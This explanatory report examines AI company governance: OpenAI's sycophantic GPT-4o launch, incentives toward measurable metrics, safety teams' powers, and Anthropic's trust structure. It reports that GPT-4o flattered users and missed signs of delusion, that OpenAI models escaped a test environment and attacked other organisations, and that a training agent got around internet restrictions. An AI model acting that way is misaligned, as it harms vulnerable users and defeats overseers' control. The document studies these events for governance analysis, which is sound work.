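OpenAI and the Times reporters agree that HH did better on the measurements, that some expert testers were uneasy, and that the company launched it because users in the test had liked it. They differ on what the testers had said. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat system, to discuss HH's sycophancy.

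Both statements could be literally true. A team might discuss sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a finding in the formal review, and OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had talked about the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But someone who read only the post-mortem would conclude that the testers had a vague concern and nobody had identified it as sycophancy. The employees' account is more specific and comes from three people, though they may have wanted to show that their colleagues had foreseen the problem. It seems more likely than not that people inside OpenAI had identified the problem before launch.

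OpenAI's account deserves more trust where it embarrasses the company, such as on the missing test and the admission that launching was "the wrong call". It is less complete about commercial motives. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests but didn't mention that HH had brought people back more often. It also didn't say who approved the launch, which Georgetown Law was still asking in July.

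Better tests would be most of the remedy if nobody had recognised the model's flattery. If the Model Behavior team had recognised it and lost the argument, OpenAI also needed to give testers' objections more weight, which depends partly on the powers of the staff who raise them.

### Strong rewards for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a general economic explanation for decisions like this one. It examines how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some of them can be measured reliably. In one example, a school can test pupils' basic skills but has no good measure of their curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers for test results, they may spend more time on basic skills and less on everything else, and pupils may end up worse off than if the school had paid a fixed salary.

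In the model, the worker receives a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. Leaving out random errors in measurement, the best reward per unit is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × s

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The term s is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If the two tasks don't compete, s is zero and the employer should pay the full value B₁. As s rises, the best reward falls, sometimes to zero or below, even though the measured task is valuable. The full formula also divides the result by a number that grows with measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk, so the best reward is weaker still when the measure is noisy.

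Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a job that is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured part. If the worker can shift effort freely between the two parts, any bonus for the measured part makes them abandon the unmeasured one, so the employer should pay a fixed wage. This result depends on their assumption that people will willingly do some work without a bonus.

Much the same thing can happen when a company picks among candidate versions of a chatbot, although a chatbot release differs from a wage contract. In the invented example below, each percentage point of users who return the next day counts as a gain of 10 units. Each person per 10,000 users whom the chatbot's flattery seriously harms counts as a loss of 10 units.

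| Invented example | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 60% | 61% |
| Score from returning users | 600 | 610 |
| People harmed per 10,000 users | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of that harm | 10 | 40 |
| Value after subtracting harm | 590 | 570 |

Version B wins by 10 if harm isn't scored, but loses by 20 if it is. The formula gives the same result. B₁ is 10, B₂ is 10 for each person spared, and s is 3 because the extra point of retention came with three more people harmed, so the best reward for retention gained this way is 10 − 10 × 3, or −20. If harm isn't scored, the company can choose the worse version even if nobody wants the harm or shifts their effort.

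A larger A/B test would not solve this by itself. With 100,000 users on each version, the difference in retention would be much too large to be due to chance. About 10 people on Version A and 40 on Version B would come to harm, but the company would find out only if somebody checked for it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. This count does not establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but it shows a kind of harm that the release process did not measure.

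The same explanation fits what happened to another proposal. Safety researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, although this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. The researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. In the spring, the benefits of the nudge were uncertain, but any drop in use would have shown up in the daily figures.

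OpenAI has a reasonable defence of those figures. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but the figures don't distinguish someone who returns for help with a spreadsheet from someone who returns because ChatGPT calls them a genius.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests three remedies. An employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, find a way to measure the neglected one, or put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that nobody has to trade them off. OpenAI already had a separate team for tone. That arrangement protects users only if whoever approves the launch gives the team's judgement real weight, and in April OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

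### New tests and a less flattering model

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. In response to what went wrong in April, it committed to acting on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

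GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward during training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

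Those results are good evidence that OpenAI started measuring the neglected part of the job, but weaker evidence about how much flattery remains, because the company used a sycophancy score in training as well as testing. A critic argued in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that punishing obvious sycophancy while still rewarding answers that please people would teach a model to flatter more subtly. Outside tests provide some reassurance. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

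OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but many users objected, and it quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. In the same month, it admitted, in a passage Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the company's assurance that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". So OpenAI was by then testing a change of personality for flattery, as it had promised, but outsiders had to rely on its own account of the result.

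### Code Orange

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that listed goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees with access to the company's Slack.

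The growth goal matters because Turley connected slow growth with the safer model and set a numerical target due in less than three months. In the terms of the 1991 model, that strengthened the reward for the measured task. A growth goal is normal for a business, and OpenAI could have met this one by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. But flattery was one proven way to raise daily use, so the tests for it now had to withstand more pressure than before.

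The pressure increased again on December 1, when Altman declared a "code red", a higher priority level than orange, according to Search Engine Journal. He delayed other projects, including advertising and AI agents, to concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). His memo called for "better use of user signals", which included the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, as Schechner and colleagues note. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the rise in use. That might be reasonable with a reliable sycophancy test in place, since a company can reward popularity more safely when it also measures the harm.

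Whether ChatGPT reached the 5% goal is not public. OpenAI missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Techmeme's *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI kept its promise to build more tests, the part of its commitment that outsiders can check most easily. It created a new evaluation for emotional reliance on its chatbot. In October 2025 it also updated GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations.

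The more important part was OpenAI's commitment to block a launch when testers object, even when the numbers look good. The best evidence that OpenAI keeps this commitment would be an update it held back for that reason. The company would have little reason to announce one, so outsiders could easily miss it. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

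OpenAI's later products give some indirect evidence that the growth campaign did not eliminate the new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in February that admirers of GPT-4o were complaining about GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, partly because its added guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. A company that cared only about daily use would be unlikely to have added those guardrails.

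GPT-4o itself is evidence on the other side. OpenAI kept selling access to it until February 13, 2026, six months after admitting its failings. This did not break the promise, which covered only launches, but the same commercial considerations apply to withdrawing a popular model. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because use had fallen, with only 0.1% of users still choosing it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. OpenAI also had far less to lose by retiring GPT-4o in February than it would have had the previous April, when the model was the default for everyone.

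## Where safety teams sit and what they can stop

The OpenAI employees who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt wrong could say so, but they could not stop the launch. AI companies also have safety teams, which test models for harm, research how to prevent it, or advise on whether to train or release a model. Some of these teams can delay or stop a product, while others can only give opinions, and you usually can't tell which from a team's name.

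### Four jobs and four powers

Companies use the word "safety" for several jobs. Some staff deal with misuse, for example by finding fraudsters and closing their accounts. Others test whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as their developers intend. Policy advisers work on how the company and governments should prepare for more capable systems. A company can expand one of these groups while cutting another, so the total number of safety staff is a poor measure of how much work goes into any particular danger.

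Safety teams also differ in their powers. A team may be able to advise the people who decide, delay a decision until it has finished a test, or veto a training run or release that an executive wants. It may also be able to appeal to the board of directors over the chief executive's head. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, gives most of the power to executives. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

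Companies sometimes follow advice. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a sexualised "adult mode" for ChatGPT after employees, advisers and investors objected, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). But OpenAI also wanted to focus on its core products, so it is hard to tell how much the objections influenced the decision.

A safety team's formal powers are of little use without practical ones. Alignment researchers need chips to train and run models for their experiments, and hiring more researchers doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. The reporting line matters because the person who influences a safety manager's pay and promotion may also be responsible for releasing the next model. Control of the launch date matters too. If a proper test takes three weeks and the launch is in two, a team that can't move the date will have to give its opinion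 before it has the results.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not securing its models well enough during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The two employees could reach top executives, which many staff cannot do, but they evidently had no power over the schedule.

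### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would research how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI promised the research "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

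*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but the sources said that leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

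One source said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The source's three possible readings would then give the team roughly these amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
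| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

OpenAI closed the team after about ten months, so its promise was tested only in the first year. OpenAI clearly fell short on the most generous reading of that promise. A single unit would have been enough for that year on the least generous reading, and the company could say that it had not yet broken its word when it shut the team down. All three readings are based on OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, so even full delivery would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

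The refused requests are better evidence than the percentage because they show what the company did when giving the team more chips meant giving someone else fewer. Chips may just have been scarce for everyone, but a company that considered this research vital would probably make exceptions, and the sources said the requests were routinely refused.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Most said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. If they are right,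 the team's resources had depended on Sutskever's influence, despite a public promise.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024. Leike resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. They may have believed this was better safety research. That would be a reason to change the team's work, but not to refuse the team chips while OpenAI's promise still stood, as the company had done.

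### Safety moves into research

OpenAI later dissolved another group, AGI Readiness, which had worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). A former employee told Obsolete that at one point only one person in a safety role there was "empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

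In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, with the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Citing Wired, Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

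Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article that criticised the change. In a memo to staff quoted in the article, Chen wrote that demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter.

The merger changed who settles disagreements between safety staff and researchers, though it did not necessarily take any people or chips away from safety. If Jain's staff want two more weeks for a test and the researchers want to start the next training run, both sides now go to Glaese, and anyone who disagrees with her goes to Chen. Both executives know the models well, and Glaese is responsible for safety as well as research. But the disagreement may never reach anyone outside the research organisation, whereas a separate safety executive would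 have had more freedom to take it to Altman.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this account without asking OpenAI for comment. The outlet later added the company's denial and said it should have asked for comment.

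| | The Financial Times' account | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the team | OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| Who does the work | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement |
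| Who is in charge | Responsibility is split by subject | All of these leaders report to Saachi Jain, head of safety |

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on most of the arrangement, in which OpenAI divided the work by subject and gave each subject to a senior person. They disagree about whether people working this way are still a team, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

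OpenAI's reply answers the criticism that nobody was left to see all the risks together, since Jain is now responsible for all of them. It does not establish whether Preparedness kept its own budget or staff who work for nobody else. Both matter if a model is dangerous because of a combination of abilities, such as planning a biological attack and hacking a supplier to get the materials, because separate specialists might each judge their own part acceptable. "Disbanded" may be too strong a word, but the evidence supports the Financial Times's main point that OpenAI broke up a central function and spread its work around.

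### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

Soon after these changes, OpenAI made some of the largest sacrifices for safety that any frontier developer has made public. On August 7, it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework, and it slowed the release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

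A second pause followed in September, after an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause in training and evaluation from September 20 to October 1.

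OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during research. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce output (inference). This is unrelated to the 20% promised to Superalignment, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not said how much of its computing it monitors, so nobody outside can work out the total cost. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

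The new rules also give some staff more power to stop work. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research staff on call have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so they can delay a training run without first persuading an executive.

On September 28, OpenAI went further and published guidelines for "safety cases", which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to start or continue. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial site, describes the review process. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of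 them can veto the run. The leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews, and the board's safety committee can see the document.

On paper, this lets the head of safety veto training runs rather than only advise on them. By November, OpenAI also required reviews before staff could use a research model and again before the model could be released. But the head of safety still reports to a research executive, who may want a run to go ahead and could penalize the person who vetoes it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and reports that the company was still putting the guidelines into practice. No one has publicly reported a veto, though OpenAI might well keep one private.

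The pauses were expensive for OpenAI, which was losing money and preparing to sell shares. The company later said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of its statement. This suggests that OpenAI does not care only about speed. But Altman said in August that the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected later ones. The pauses also partly protected OpenAI itself, since another escape could have led to lawsuits, regulation and the loss of business customers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the August measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its own announcement listed that attack as one of the two developments behind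 them.

OpenAI has not said who decided on the August slowdown. If Altman and the chief scientist did, the pauses show that OpenAI's leaders will stop work when they are alarmed, but not that the safety staff could have stopped the work if the leaders had been calm.

### The same powers at other companies

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic decided not to pause that August. It pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes its view that those safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. Anthropic may well have been right about its own models, but outsiders did not learn from its decision whether its safety staff could have forced a pause.

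Most frontier developers publish policies on dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has safeguards for them. Such a commitment binds the whole company. It gives the safety team power only if the policy also specifies who decides that the condition has been met. The table compares OpenAI's 2026 rules with the 2025 versions of the other companies' policies, which may have changed since.

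| Company | Advise | Delay | Veto | Appeal to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | Staff on call can pause a run after an unresolved alert | Head of safety can veto a training run | Board committee oversees decisions and can see safety cases |
| Anthropic | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards | Not stated for staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together | Board hears of decisions before the company proceeds; complaints about the officer can go to directors |
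| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils review plans | Release waits until a governance body accepts the safety case | The body can refuse; no separate veto stated for safety staff | Not stated |
| Meta | Teams assess risks for senior leaders | Leaders can ask for more tests or safeguards | Leaders decide; no safety veto stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Named "risk owners" handle particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; staff may take urgent concerns to government agencies |

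Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to a built-in veto for someone with a safety role, because its policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to take part in the decision. However, the policy did not specify what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. Google DeepMind's governance body could in principle refuse a release, but the power this gives safety staff depends on who sits on it. Meta and xAI have said the least. Their safety staff may have informal influence, but it can disappear when a manager leaves, as it did for Superalignment.

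### Inside research or apart from it

There is a good case for putting safety staff among the researchers. Teams make many of the important choices early, when they pick training data and decide which behaviour to reward, and those choices are hard to undo by the time an outside reviewer sees the finished model. Alignment work often means changing the training itself. In August, OpenAI said it was applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, which would be difficult for a department that only received finished models. The Next Web also says that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

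The argument against embedding safety testers in the team that builds a model is that people find it hard to say no to their own project. An embedded tester shares the team's deadline, has probably helped build the model, and may depend on its success for a promotion. Separate reviewers have less to lose by objecting, but they may understand less about the model and hear about it later.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examines how oversight loses influence at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has ethical oversight, but it has little practical effect on decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image, because the people running the oversight may be sincere. Frimpong argues that competition shortens the time for review and pushes ethics staff into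 advisory roles. He also argues that responsibility is divided among so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute.

His account of Google is relevant to the Preparedness reorganisation. Google spread ethical oversight across engineering, policy, legal, product and research teams. This made ethics more visible in the company but, he argues, weakened the authority of the people responsible for it. He also describes the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as dismissals, although Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

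The study can't establish that competition causes any of this. Frimpong worked alone and used only public documents, as he acknowledges. He also chose companies that already had documented controversies or internal dissent, so conflict at all four is unsurprising, and he had no calmer company to compare them with. He found much less visible conflict at Microsoft but still cites it as evidence that mature oversight can weaken under pressure. An equally good reading is that Microsoft's oversight was working. The paper is more useful for the questions it suggests, such as whether safety reviewers can veto a release, whom they report to and whether they can still change a decision when delay is costly.

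Frimpong recommends both building ethical review into model development and release approvals and separating safety oversight more clearly from commercial incentives. The two are compatible if different people do different jobs. Alignment researchers need to work on the training, so they belong in research. The people who decide whether the evidence is good enough should have careers that don't depend on the research schedule. OpenAI's dissenting reports follow this logic, since their writers come from another team, but everyone involved may still answer to the same research executives. The board's committee is further removed from those executives, and so are the embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators OpenAI began admitting in November 2026.

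A separate safety team does not help much without resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name, a famous leader and a public promise of computing power, and it still did not get the chips it wanted. A small review group with a guaranteed budget and the right to postpone a launch would probably stop more than a large department with neither.

### What resignations and staff letters can show

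Safety staff who lose an argument can leave, and many have left OpenAI. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who left in the months before May 2024, besides Sutskever and Leike. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. In 2026 Heidecke left, as did the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Josh Achiam. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, then resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

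A list of names like this is weaker evidence than it looks. Safety was not the only part of OpenAI losing people. Twelve executives left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including the chief revenue officer and Brad Lightcap, a former finance chief who wanted to start something new. People also leave because of illness, better offers or quarrels with colleagues. Those who leave in protest are the ones who disagreed most, and colleagues who think the company is doing well have no reason to publish a letter saying so.

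Employees' silence isn't good evidence of contentment either. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the rule existed. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But departing employees could not have known that it never would, and some had a lot of money at stake.

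Outsiders learn most from a resignation when the person leaving makes a specific claim that others can confirm. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", and five other people backed him up. His broader judgement about shiny products is harder to check. He repeated it to the Financial Times in 2026, after joining Anthropic, a competitor.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. In an open letter after their dismissal, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the norms of the time. They addressed the letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety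 Advisory Group and another advisory body, so it was in effect an appeal to the board. The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right about the dismissals.

Korbak and his two colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. The signatures show wide concern about the speed of AI, but not opposition to management, because the frontier companies had backed the same petition. More troublingly, the three said their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is hard to check, because the people who could confirm or deny it still work at OpenAI and, if it is true, have good reason to keep quiet.

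## Who can overrule a chief executive

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 sent their letter partly to a committee of directors. That was a natural place to appeal, because a company's board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. How far a board can go against an executive depends on who chooses the directors, what their legal duties are, and whether the company could keep running after a dismissal.

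### What directors owe, and who can sue

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, fall under Delaware corporate law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must make decisions carefully, put the company's interests ahead of their own, and run it for the long-term benefit of its shareholders. They can spend heavily on safety if they believe it will pay, for example by preventing lawsuits. Courts seldom second-guess directors who have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest.

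Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than those of an ordinary company. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion but might help someone attack a hospital that has no dealings with the company. An ordinary company's directors would need to explain how a delay serves the shareholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation could delay solely to protect the patients. They could also release the model, because the law requires them to balance the interests involved but doesn't fix how much each should count. Anthropic says its status as a public benefit corporation gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh wider effects when deciding whether to deploy a system.

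Delaware allows only shareholders to sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the company. If the company is on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that would be about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is still private, so a group of shareholders would need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. The hospital's patients could not sue over the balance, though they might have other claims against the company. Investors are also more likely to complain that directors gave up too much profit than too little. The legal form therefore does little to make careless directors change, though it protects those who want to be careful.

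### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the trust fits with five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) gives further details in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

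| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
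| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' majority does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of their stakes, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still control 50.1% of the vote.

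When most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public vote. If 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes go to it too, so the Class A holders decide. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so over time power should shift from the founders to the trustees.

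The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

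### Three disputes at Anthropic

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would need the board to fire him. The trust elects four of the board's seven members, and if those four refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would do it. But the founders' vote normally decides the other three seats, so the trust has a majority only if all four of its seats are filled and all four directors agree.

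*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post (loops, 2026), found that one of the trust's board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote would still not have removed him. He could have decided ties on most other subjects. Even if the board dismissed him as chief executive, he would probably remain a director, because the founders' vote decides his seat.

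A dispute over the trust's own powers could end differently, because Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch" in an article about a Harvard Law paper that nevertheless judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's. Outsiders could not examine the terms for three years. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque on October 22, 2026. Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its S-1 four days later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

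Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the employees' votes, though limited, would decide a conflict between the founders and the trustees. Many employees joined because they cared about safety, and they know more about the models than any investor does. But they also have a lot of money in the company's shares, and the founders are their bosses. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock and the votes that come with it.

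The trustees have the least direct power over a release. Anthropic states in its S-1 that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. The board could order them to wait. Its safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

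The trust can block important decisions, as Bilanz wrote, but only indirectly. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected could press their directors to stop the transfer and replace any who refused. Replacing directors might work for a transaction that takes months, but if the trustees heard on Monday that the company planned to release a model on Thursday, they would have to persuade the existing directors.

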